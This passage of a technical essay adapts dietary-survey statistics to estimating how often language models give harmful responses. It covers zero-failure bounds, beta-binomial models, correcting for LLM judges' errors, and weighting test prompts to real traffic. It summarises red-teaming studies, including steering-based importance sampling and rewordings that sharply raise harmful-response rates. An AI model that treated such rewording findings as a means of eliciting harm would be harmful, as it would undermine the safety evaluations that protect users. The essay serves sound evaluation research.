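| Water, 2.5th percentile | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| Water, 5th percentile | 60 | 51 | 58 |
| Water, median | 515 | 508 | 593 |
| Fat spread, 25th percentile | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fat spread, 95th percentile | 56 | 51 | 58 |

Ost and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire improves estimates of the low percentiles and has no benefit for the high ones. At the 5th percentile for water, however, the estimate without the questionnaire was closer to the truth. For fat spread, the questionnaire made the estimate of the 95th percentile worse in this simulation.

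The test was also easy, because it measured the benefit of adding perfect information to a nearly correct model. The researchers simulated true intakes from the same kind of model they then fitted, with beta-distributed frequencies among consumers, so the test could not show what happens when the frequencies follow a different distribution. The simulated questionnaire identified every never-consumer correctly, which a real one would not.

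The model was less correct for water. The researchers simulated three age groups separately but fitted one model to all of them, and they attribute the low estimates for water to this difference. The estimated median was 13% to 14% too low with or without the questionnaire, because knowing who never drinks water could not correct the model's error about the people who do.

The main finding still makes sense for prompts. A prompt with a high failure rate usually fails at least once in testing, so the estimated share of such prompts depends little on whether the prompts with no observed failures fail rarely or never. The difference matters at the low end of the distribution, which dietary researchers need to find people who get too little of a nutrient and testers need to forecast failures over thousands of attempts.

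### When no prompt fails at all

A test may also produce no failures on any prompt. If all $N$ responses are independent and each is harmful with probability $\mu$, the chance of no failure is $(1-\mu)^N$. The largest rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-\mu)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to safety benchmarks and credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Ruling out a rate of 1% at this level takes 299 clean trials.

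A test with no failures is much weaker evidence about rarer harms. Kaur calculates that if none of 520 prompts fails (the size of the benchmark AdvBench), the result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

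Kaur's calculations assume approximately independent trials, but five responses to the same prompt are not independent if prompts differ in how often they fail. If a prompt never fails, its second response adds no information about the population beyond the first. With 5,000 clean responses from 5,000 separate prompts, the bound on the usual rate would be 3/5,000, or 0.06%. If the responses came from 1,000 prompts, five from each, the bound would depend on how much the prompts differ.

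| Source of 5,000 clean responses | 95% upper bound on the usual rate |
|---|---|
| 5,000 prompts, one response each | 0.06% |
| 1,000 prompts, five responses each, all with the same rate | 0.06% |
| The same, beta distribution with $\alpha+\beta = 5$ | 0.08% |
| The same, beta distribution with $\alpha+\beta = 1$ | 0.13% |
| The same, every prompt fails either always or never | 0.30% |

The beta rows are calculated by setting the chance that one prompt gives five harmless responses, raised to the power of 1,000, equal to 0.05. A test without failures contains no information about $\alpha+\beta$, so the tester has to assume a value or take one from a similar test. The last row is three divided by the number of prompts and requires no assumption about how much the prompts differ.

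The last row is also realistic for some systems. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates how often rare events occur when random inputs are given to models that always choose the most likely next piece of text. These models give the same response every time they get the same prompt, so only new prompts add information.

None of these bounds applies to a single prompt. Five harmless responses to one prompt are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% for that prompt. The bounds also assume that the judge would have flagged a failure if one had occurred.

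### What could take the questionnaire's place

The counts cannot separate prompts that never fail from those that rarely do, so a tester needs other information. *Zero Inflation as a Missing Data Problem* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for data in which some recorded zeros hide another value. The data alone do not identify the hidden values, so the paper uses proxy variables. For a language model, a tester could collect more responses to a few prompts, or use the model's own probabilities or the text of the prompt.

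Sampling a few clean prompts many times is the simplest of these. Suppose the tester in the worked example picks 50 of the 963 clean prompts at random and samples each 1,000 more times. If 90.6% of all prompts never fail, about 3 of the 50 should produce at least one failure. The expected number is about 10 under the beta distribution and about 46 under the three-rate population. This test would therefore distinguish populations that the five-response test could not, but it would take 50,000 responses, ten times as many as the original test.

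Kazdan and colleagues do something similar automatically, with a sampling rule that always picks the problem with the fewest successes. But their proof that the estimates converge requires every success rate to be above zero. In a safety test, where each failure counts as a success for this rule, even one prompt that never fails breaks that requirement. Once all the other prompts have failed at least once, the rule will send every remaining attempt to the prompts that never fail. That would be wasteful for fitting a beta-binomial, although it would produce exactly the data needed to estimate a spike at zero.

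Large samples suggest that many prompts with no failures in testing can still fail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any special wording to get past refusals. When the models always chose the most likely next piece of text, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo 3 7B to 0.3%. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests and Olmo to 17.9%. These shares depend heavily on the judge, because one that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would, in a test of this size, flag at least one response for 63% of the prompts that never fail.

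Ten thousand samples per prompt are expensive, so Angell and colleagues also used *importance sampling*. They made a copy of the model more likely to give harmful responses by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, a technique called steering. They then sampled from the steered copy and corrected for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability of response $x$ under the original model, $q(x)$ its probability under the steered one, and $h(x)$ equals 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate from $k$ responses is

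$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\, h(x_j).$$

A harmful response that is 10,000 times more likely under the steered model than under the original model therefore counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. This works because language models calculate the probability of everything they write. Nutritionists have no equivalent method because they can't calculate the probability that someone would eat a particular meal. The researchers report that the method matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 responses are enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

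Some estimates are far lower. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated rate is five in a trillion, so in practice the prompt would never fail. But the comparison with direct sampling leaves out requests that had no harmful response in 10,000 samples, which are the ones where testers most need the method. If the steered model rarely produces some kind of harmful response that the original model can give, the estimate will usually be too low, and the data won't show the error. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

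Other methods need no steered copy. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the original model to generate many responses in parallel. They pause generation at intervals and shift the sampling effort to the unfinished responses that look most likely to become harmful. In their experiments on safety tasks, this method was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling.

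In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower bound on a prompt's failure rate. They use the model's internal features to decide which continuations to explore first, and report useful bounds even for extremely small rates. A lower bound above zero proves that the prompt can fail, no matter how many harmless responses it produced in testing.

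The text of a prompt could also help predict how often it fails, as nutritionists use questionnaire answers to help predict how often someone eats a food. The National Cancer Institute expected such answers to help mainly with the tails of the distribution, but had not yet measured by how much. Each prompt would get its own beta distribution, centred on a rate predicted from features such as its topic or wording. Jiang and colleagues fitted a beta-binomial in this way, around a separate prediction for each of 1,400 mathematics questions with ten responses each, then tested it on 1,387 other questions. A tester would still have to assume the shape of the distribution around each prediction, including how many rates are close to zero.

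A prompt's topic is unlikely to be enough to predict how often it produces harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without trying to get past refusals. On Llama 3.1 8B, the original wording of a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated rate of about one in eight million, but the most harmful rewording had a rate of 28%. A tester who tried only the original wording could have marked the request as never failing and missed the harmful rewording.

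Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, train a program to predict from a prompt how many responses a model will give up to its first unsafe one. They treat prompts that produced no unsafe responses in testing as medical researchers treat patients who are still alive when a trial ends. In both cases, the event has not happened yet, and the data do not show when it will. The method gives each prompt a lower bound on the number of responses, set so that, for example, 90% of new prompts should not fail before reaching their bound. A prompt that never fails always meets its bound, so the method does not need to separate prompts that fail rarely from those that never fail.

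Davidov and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds approximately even if the underlying predictions are poor or the responses to one prompt depend on each other. However, the guarantee covers new prompts as a group, not each one, and they must come from the same population as the test prompts. The tester must also fix the number of samples for each prompt before seeing any responses, which rules out a sampling rule like that of Kazdan and colleagues. A tester can check a bound of 1,000 tries only on prompts that may receive at least 1,000 samples, so they cannot use the method to certify safety far beyond the number of responses they are willing to collect.

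## Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The dietary model lets people misstate how much they ate, but it assumes that they report a food if and only if they ate it. The calculations so far have made a similar assumption, that the judge flags a response if and only if it is harmful. Every real judge makes some mistakes. It can pass dangerous instructions because they come with a disclaimer, or flag a refusal because it names the drug the user asked about. When harmful responses are rare, even an accurate judge can produce more false flags than true ones.

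### From flagged responses to harmful ones

Two rates describe the errors of a yes-or-no judge. Its *sensitivity*, $s$, is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its *false positive rate*, $f$, is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If a share $\mu$ of all responses is harmful, the *flagged rate* is

$$q = s\mu + f(1-\mu) = f + (s-f)\mu.$$

Suppose the usual rate is 1%, and a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Of 5,000 responses, 50 are harmful, and the judge flags 45 of them, along with about 50 of the 4,950 harmless ones. The judge therefore flags 1.89% of responses, nearly double the true rate, and 52% of the flags are false.

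Solving the equation for $\mu$ gives a correction:

$$\mu = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, it gives $(0.0189 - 0.01)/(0.90 - 0.01)$, or 1%.

This judge's false flags and missed failures cancel out when the true failure rate is 9.1%. The flagged rate is too high for models that fail less often and too low for models that fail more often, so uncorrected results make models look more alike than they are.

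The example treats $f$ as known, but a tester has to estimate it. Suppose people check 500 harmless responses and find that the judge flagged five of them. The estimate of $f$ is then 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.33% to 2.3%. The corrected rate is 1.7% at the low end of that interval and −0.5% at the high end. A rate can't be negative, so the −0.5% means that false flags alone could account for every flag in the test.

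Errors in $s$ matter much less. If the true sensitivity were 80% or 100%, the corrected rate would be 1.13% or 0.90%. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) show that a small error in $s$ has $\mu/(1-\mu)$ times the effect of an equal error in $f$, or 1/99 of the effect when the true rate $\mu$ is 1%. A tester estimating how often a mostly safe model fails should therefore worry first about harmless responses that the judge flags.

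The harmful-response rate of 5.33% in Anthropic's 2026 system card is also a flagged rate. If the judge's sensitivity were 90%, the true rate would be 4.9% if $f$ were 1%, but only 0.4% if $f$ were 5%.

### Comparing the judge with human labels directly

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, does not need $s$ or $f$. It uses a validation set, a random sample of responses that people have labeled as well as the judge. The tester calculates how far the judge's flagged rate exceeds the human rate in that sample, and subtracts the difference from the flagged rate in the main test:

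$$\hat\mu_{\text{PPI}} = \hat q - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}(\hat y_j - y_j).$$

$V$ is the number of responses in the validation set. The judge's label $\hat y_j$ is 1 for a flag, and the human label $y_j$ is 1 for a harmful response. Suppose the judge flags 1.89% of the 5,000 responses in the main test. In a separate validation set of 500 responses, the judge flags nine, and people label five of the 500 as harmful. The judge overstates the rate by 4/500, or 0.8 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 1.09%.

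A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and lets the judge adjust them:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat q - \hat q_V).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the harmful rate according to the human labels, and $\hat q_V$ is the judge's flagged rate on the same responses. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how much more often flagged responses are harmful than unflagged ones. In the example, 48% of flagged responses are harmful, compared with 0.1% of unflagged ones, a difference of about 0.48. The best $\lambda$ is slightly lower, at 0.43, because $\hat q_V$ is itself an estimate. The corrected rate is then 1.04%.

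*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives large-sample formulas for the accuracy of these methods. For the example, with 5,000 judged responses and a validation set of 500, the formulas give these standard errors.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.56 |
| PPI | 0.50 |
| The 500 human labels alone | 0.44 |
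| PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ | 0.35 |
| Maximum likelihood, if $s$ and $f$ were known exactly | 0.19 |

The uncorrected flagged rate also has a standard error of 0.19 points, but it is centred on 1.89% instead of 1%.

Both simple corrections do worse here than discarding the judge's labels. The judge disagrees with people on 1.09% of responses, while only 1% are harmful, so estimating the judge's errors is at least as hard as estimating the failure rate itself. PPI++ avoids this problem by giving the judge less weight. The figures are rough because 500 random responses would include only about five harmful ones. The formulas also assume independent responses, so the errors would be somewhat larger with five responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

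Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard estimator beats the best version of PPI++ for yes-or-no labels. They also tested the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. Two judge models predicted which answer people had preferred, and the researchers used the human labels for only a random tenth of the comparisons. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals from PPI++ were about 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100. In several of these tests, intervals based on the raw judge labels never contained the true win rate.

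The win rates in that test were near 50%, and the simulations in the same paper used true rates between 10% and 90%. The ranking of the methods follows from the formulas and should hold for rarer failures, but neither experiment shows how well the intervals work when a validation set contains five failures or none.

### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

Maximum likelihood estimates $\mu$, $s$ and $f$ together. A response with both labels falls into one of four groups, and a response with only the judge's label into one of two:

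| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| People label it harmful | $\mu s$ | $\mu(1-s)$ |
| People label it harmless | $(1-\mu)f$ | $(1-\mu)(1-f)$ |
| No human label | $f+(s-f)\mu$ | $1-f-(s-f)\mu$ |

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all responses, and a computer finds the three values that make it largest. The estimate of $\mu$ can't be negative, because the search covers only values from 0 to 1. In large samples, the method is as precise as the best version of PPI++.

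Shen and colleagues add limits on $s$ and $f$, derived from the validation set, and call the result constrained maximum likelihood. For $f$, they start with a uniform distribution over all possible values, update it with the counts of flagged and unflagged harmless responses to get a beta distribution, and use the middle 75% of that distribution as the permitted range. With five false flags among 500 harmless responses, $f$ must lie between about 0.7% and 1.8%. If the judge caught all five harmful responses in the validation set, the same method requires $s$ to lie between 71% and 98%.

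These limits change the answer only when the unlabeled responses would otherwise pull $s$ or $f$ outside them. They make the estimate steadier but add some bias, because a 75% range will often exclude the true value. Shen and colleagues show that fixing $s$ and $f$ at slightly wrong values can still beat ordinary maximum likelihood with little data. With enough data, the bias outweighs the gain in steadiness. Ranges built from the validation set reduce this risk because they narrow with more labels, but the proofs do not cover limits estimated from the same labels as the failure rate.

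In a test on unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the constraints gave a modest improvement. They reduced the mean squared error by around 9% compared with the best existing methods, which makes the typical error about 5% smaller. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group reduced the mean squared error by more than 30% when human labels were scarce. Most of the improvement therefore came from accounting for the judge being more accurate on some responses than on others.

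### Corrections that failed in practice

The impossible negative rates occur in real data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often four language models recommended items missing from the catalog they were meant to draw on. A judge model checked each title, and a person checked 201 titles to measure the judge's errors. The judge rejected 0.6% to 2.7% of each model's film recommendations. After the Rogan-Gladen correction, three of the four rates fell below zero.

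Ravikumar attributes this to the validation set, which contained only three films that were really missing from the catalog. Three labels are far too few to estimate $s$, the share of failures (here, missing films) that the judge recognizes. But a corrected rate becomes negative only when $f$ exceeds the flagged rate. The published error figures imply that the judge wrongly rejected one of the 40 sampled films that were in the catalog, so $f$ is 2.5%, which is above three of the four flagged rates.

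Ravikumar's sampling method probably made $f$ too high. Ravikumar stratified the sample by an earlier verdict on whether each title was in the catalog, and the judge rejected about 9% of the sampled films, compared with 0.6% to 2.7% in the full results. A sample with extra flagged items also has extra false flags, so the tester has to weight the items back to their real proportions before calculating $f$. Safety testers are also tempted to oversample flagged responses, because checking those is the quickest way to find harmful ones.

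A missing signal causes a different failure. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. People read complete conversations and compared the problems they found with those the automated check reported. In one batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 separate defects.

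With $q = 0$, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero or less whatever $s$ and $f$ are, so no correction can recover the 23 defects. The tester can still bound the true rate if they know $s$. Since $q$ is at least $s\mu$, the true rate is at most $q/s$. By the rule of three, 100 clean conversations limit $q$ to about 3%. The true rate is then at most about 3.3% if the judge catches 90% of failures, and about 15% if it catches 20%. In this batch the check caught none of the known defects, so its sensitivity could have been zero, in which case a clean result would set no limit on the true rate.

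A test with no flags can also be a sign that something is wrong with the judge. A judge with $f = 1\%$ should flag about 50 of 5,000 responses even if all of them are harmless. If it flags none, it is not behaving as it did on the validation set.

Despite the low detection rate in the ordering study, the judge model noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. Its scoring categories did not cover most of these problems, and the check that could block a release relied only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, not on the judge's scores. The $s$ in a correction therefore has to describe the whole pipeline that produces the published flag, including any threshold or filter after the judge.

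A judge's error rates also change with the model under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judge models mark answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. The difference $s - f$ summarizes judge quality and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. One of the judges, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so a correction based on error rates from one model did not suit the other.

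| Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen, judged by Mistral Large | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate corrections | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using one shared correction made the comparison worse than using none, and gave a confident answer in the wrong direction. PPI++ got the direction right but estimated the lead at three times its true size. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, a tester should make a weaker claim instead of looking for a better estimator.

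The same problem could affect a safety comparison even with a much better judge. Suppose two models both give harmful responses 1% of the time, but the newer one writes longer refusals, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its harmless responses instead of 1%. The judge then flags 2.88% of the newer model's responses. A tester who reuses the older model's $f$ gets a corrected rate of 2.1% and reports that the newer model is harmful about twice as often.

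### Judge errors inside the prompt-level model

All these corrections concern the average over prompts. To estimate how failures spread across prompts, the judge's errors have to go inside the beta-binomial model. If the judge has the same error rates on every prompt and errs independently on each response, prompt $i$ has the flag rate

$$r_i = f + (s-f)\,p_i.$$

The number of flags in $m$ responses then follows a binomial distribution with rate $r_i$ instead of $p_i$. To get the probability of $y$ flags, the tester averages over the beta distribution of prompt-level rates as before:

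$$\Pr(x_i = y) = \int_0^1 \binom{m}{y}\, r^y (1-r)^{m-y}\,\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\,dp, \qquad r = f+(s-f)p.$$

The integral no longer has the simple form it had with a perfect judge, but a computer can evaluate it quickly. The tester still needs a validation set to estimate $s$ and $f$, because a prompt that never fails but is falsely flagged 1% of the time produces the same counts as a prompt that fails 1% of the time and is judged perfectly.

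A judge can also make the same mistake on every response to one prompt. For example, a model might always answer a prompt about medication with careful safety advice, and the judge might flag every answer because it discusses doses. The following table shows the effect of both kinds of error on the earlier test of 1,000 prompts with five responses each, where rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 1%. The judge's sensitivity is 90% and its average false positive rate is 1%. In the last column, the judge flags every response to 1% of the prompts and makes no false flags elsewhere.

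| Flags out of 5 | Perfect judge | Independent false flags | False flags on the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 963 | 919 | 956 |
| 1 | 27 | 71 | 25 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 or 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Independent false flags mostly land on prompts that would otherwise have none, so they look like rare failures spread over many prompts. They raise the number of prompts with exactly one flag from 27 to 71. A tester who ignores the judge's errors and uses a beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the flag rates would estimate that 36% of prompts have a failure rate above 1%, when the true share is 12.2%. The tester would also predict that 42% of prompts will fail at least once in 100 tries, when the true figure is 14.6%.

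Including the correct $s$ and $f$ in the likelihood removes this bias. A prompt with one flag out of five then has an estimated rate of 4.2%, compared with 10.5% under a perfect judge, because a single flag from this judge is often false.

Persistent errors produce ten prompts with five flags each. These prompts would top any list of the model's worst weaknesses, although their true rates are no higher than those of other prompts. More repeats would not correct this, because the share of flags on each prompt converges to that prompt's $r_i$. A statistical model that assumes the same $f$ for all prompts would attribute the flags to real differences between prompts rather than to false positives, because five independent false flags on one prompt would occur only once in ten billion prompts.

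The corrected average is still right in this case. Both kinds of error give a flagged rate of 1.89%, which the Rogan-Gladen formula corrects to 1%, as long as the average $f$ comes from the same mix of prompts. But the validation set has to include many prompts. If it consists of five responses to each of 100 prompts, it will contain on average about one prompt that the judge always misjudges, and quite often none. Its 500 labels then provide little more information about $f$ than 100 labels from separate prompts would.

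People can find the worst persistent false alarms with little reading, by checking one or two responses from every prompt that the judge flags nearly every time. In the example, there are about ten such prompts. Persistent misses are harder to find, because if the judge always passes a certain kind of harmful response, the prompts that produce it are mixed in with more than 900 others that have no flags.

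It is not yet known how much of a real judge's error recurs on the same prompt. Chen and colleagues assume fixed error rates and leave rates that vary by item to future work. Indirect evidence suggests that much of the error is systematic. In Ravikumar's study, the judge disagreed with the human labels on 2.3% of films, 7.5% of local businesses and 21.8% of toys, so its errors clustered by type of item.

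### Errors that people repeat in every dietary recall

Dietary recalls have the same weakness, as Hegsted's objection about underreporting showed. Adding a bias that person $i$ repeats in every recall, $b_i$, to the earlier model of daily intake gives

$$R_{ij} = \mu + u_i + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Subtracting one of a person's recalls from another cancels their personal bias $b_i$ as well as their usual intake $u_i$, so correcting for day-to-day variation leaves differences in personal bias mixed in with differences in usual intake.

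To measure this bias, researchers need a reference that doesn't depend on what people say. The National Cancer Institute's *Observing Protein & Energy Nutrition (OPEN) Study* provided one for 484 adults aged 40 to 69 in Maryland in 1999 and 2000. Each participant completed two 24-hour recalls and two questionnaires about their usual diet. They also drank doubly labeled water, which contains traceable forms of hydrogen and oxygen. How quickly the body loses these forms shows how much energy a person uses, which is close to the energy they eat if their weight is stable. Nitrogen in urine collected over 24 hours gave a similar check on protein intake.

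People reported eating less energy than they used. According to the review *Dietary assessment methods in epidemiological research*, the OPEN participants underreported energy more than protein, which suggests that they left out fat, carbohydrate or alcohol in particular. Those who ate more also underreported more, so the error depended on the quantity that researchers wanted to measure. Underreporting was also worse the second time people answered.

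OPEN also showed that validating one flawed instrument against another can understate the effect of the first one's errors. Studies of diet and disease often use a questionnaire and estimate its error from 24-hour recalls. This works only if errors in the recalls are unrelated to errors in the questionnaire and to true intake. *Structure of dietary measurement error* (Kipnis, Subar and colleagues, 2003) compared both instruments with the biomarkers. For total protein or energy, questionnaire error could shrink a true doubling of disease risk to an apparent increase of 10% or less. Using recalls as the reference could understate such weakening by up to 60%, for protein adjusted for energy intake.

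The direction of the bias differs between nutrients. *Validation of the Brasil-Nutri software for 24-hour dietary recall using recovery biomarkers* checks two recalls from each of 80 Brazilian adults against biomarkers. The adults reported 15% less energy than they used and 38% less sodium than was estimated from their urine, but 8% more protein. Correcting protein with the factor for energy would have made the protein estimate worse.

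Biomarkers can serve as a validation set for a larger survey. *Comparison of Two Methods* used data from 451 OPEN participants to build models of underreporting and applied them to energy intakes from a US national survey. The National Cancer Institute also lists a 2008 paper that used biomarkers to adjust the distribution of usual energy intake for misreporting. As when correcting a judge's mistakes, the adjustment is right only if people in the larger survey misreport in the same way as those in the validation study.

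Such checks are still rare. *Epidemiologic analyses with error-prone exposures* (Shaw, Deffner and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 26 studies of diet and disease that adjusted for error with the most common method. Fourteen relied on another self-report or food record, six on repeats of the same instrument, and only five on a biomarker. Shaw and colleagues warn that adjusting only for variation within a person may not be enough if the instrument has systematic errors.

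### What could serve as a biomarker for harm

Doubly labeled water is useful because its errors do not depend on anyone's memory. A comparable reference for harmful responses would have errors unrelated to the judge's. Human labels are the usual choice, and every correction described here treats them as the truth. Each method therefore estimates the rate people would have found by labeling every response.

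The rate that human raters find can be wrong. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the raters catch 90% of harmful responses but label 0.5% of harmless ones as harmful. They would find a rate of 1.4%. PPI and the other corrections would then converge on 1.4%, and a larger validation set would only narrow the interval around it.

Careful raters disagree even about fairly concrete problems. In the study of the ordering agent, two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations and agreed on 72. But one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, which gives a defect rate of 19% or 11% depending on the annotator. In nearly all the disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect that the other noticed. More readers or a second pass will find more of these defects, but further reading won't settle a disagreement about whether a detailed answer on drug safety counts as harmful.

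For disputes of that kind, the tester has to define what $\mu$ measures. It could be the share of responses that a majority of a stated panel would call harmful, or the share of qualified raters who would call a response harmful, averaged over responses. Both can be measured. If 30% of raters would call a certain response harmful, it counts as 0 under the majority rule and 0.3 under the average. A description of the panel and its instructions is therefore as necessary to a published rate as an interval.

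Adding more AI judges is cheaper, but they may make the same errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared criticisms of 82 scientific papers from human reviewers and three AI models. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Some of that overlap probably reflects agreement on real flaws, and reviewing papers differs from recognizing harm. Still, agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that they are right, much as a recall that agrees with a questionnaire is weak evidence about what someone ate.

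The closest counterpart to a biomarker is a check of what a response does. If an agent has tools, a tester can check whether it deleted a file, sent money or placed an order without confirmation. If a model writes malicious code, a tester can run it in an isolated environment to see whether it works. Such a check does not depend on how dangerous the text sounds, so it could reveal whether a judge flags code that looks alarming but does nothing, or misses working malicious code because it looks ordinary.

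These checks work for only some harms, just as biomarkers exist for only some nutrients. Testing whether advice encourages self-harm by giving it to people at risk would be unethical, and whether a partial weapon recipe helps someone depends on what they already know. A tester could measure a judge's error rates on harms that have an outcome check and apply those rates to harms that don't. But the Brazilian participants underreported sodium and overreported protein in the same interviews, and a judge's errors may differ just as much between malicious code and medical advice.

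## From test prompts to the prompts people send

A usual rate is an average over a population of prompts, so it changes when the population does, even if the model stays the same. Dietary researchers plan for this when they choose survey participants. For the US national nutrition survey, they pick people at random with known probabilities, and include more people from some groups, such as older adults, than their share of the population. They then give each participant a weight, roughly one divided by the probability of being picked, so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population.

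Safety testers rarely have such probabilities. They write prompts themselves or select ones on which earlier models failed. To estimate a rate for real use, they have to decide how many real prompts each test prompt stands for. If that number is $w_i$ for prompt $i$, the usual rate is

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose a test set has 500 hard prompts with an average failure rate of 10% and 500 ordinary prompts with an average of 0.01%. The plain average is about 5%. If one prompt in 500 is hard in real traffic, the average weighted by traffic is $0.002 \times 10\% + 0.998 \times 0.01\%$, or about 0.03%.

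The weighted rate depends heavily on the share of hard prompts in traffic and the failure rate on ordinary prompts, and the test barely measures either. If one in 100 prompts were hard, the weighted rate would be 0.11%. With five responses to each of the 500 ordinary prompts, the tester should expect 0.25 failures, so most such tests would find none. By the rule of three, finding none would still be consistent with a failure rate on ordinary prompts as high as 0.12%, four times the weighted rate for all traffic. If the test set contained only hard prompts, as many do, no choice of weights could make up for the missing data on ordinary prompts.

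### Hard prompts and real traffic at OpenAI

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for several OpenAI models both on hard prompts and in traffic. The hard prompts are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The traffic rates come from about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, which a grader model labeled.

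| GPT-5.4 | Unsafe responses to hard prompts | Unsafe responses per 100,000 in traffic | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |

No single factor converts the rate on hard prompts into the rate in traffic. Violence has a much higher rate than sexual content on the hard prompts but a much lower one in traffic. The researchers also tried a separate conversion for each category, fitted to three earlier models. For violence, it predicted 12.1 unsafe responses per 100,000, close to the real figure. For non-violent wrongdoing, it predicted 0.7, a sixteenth of the real figure, because GPT-5.4 had stopped failing on that set of hard prompts.

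Hard prompts were also poor at predicting whether a new model would be safer than the last. In 13 cases, the rate of harmful outputs in traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, and the hard prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in seven of them.

### Sampling what people see

After a release, a developer can sample real use. In a random sample, most labels would go to harmless material, so it makes sense to oversample material that looks risky and correct for that in the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has done this daily for over a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. The system measures content posted by users, not AI outputs, but the sampling method would work for either.

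The system estimates *prevalence*, the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. If item $j$ had $C_j$ views in a day, and $Y_j$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, prevalence is $\sum_j C_j Y_j / \sum_j C_j$. An existing safety classifier gives each item a risk score $a_j$. The system then draws items with probability

$$d_j \propto C_j\,(a_j + \epsilon),$$

where the small constant $\epsilon$ gives even the safest-looking items some chance of selection. A language model labels the sampled items, and the estimate divides each item's views by its probability of selection:

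$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_{j} C_j Y_j / d_j}{\sum_{j} C_j / d_j}.$$

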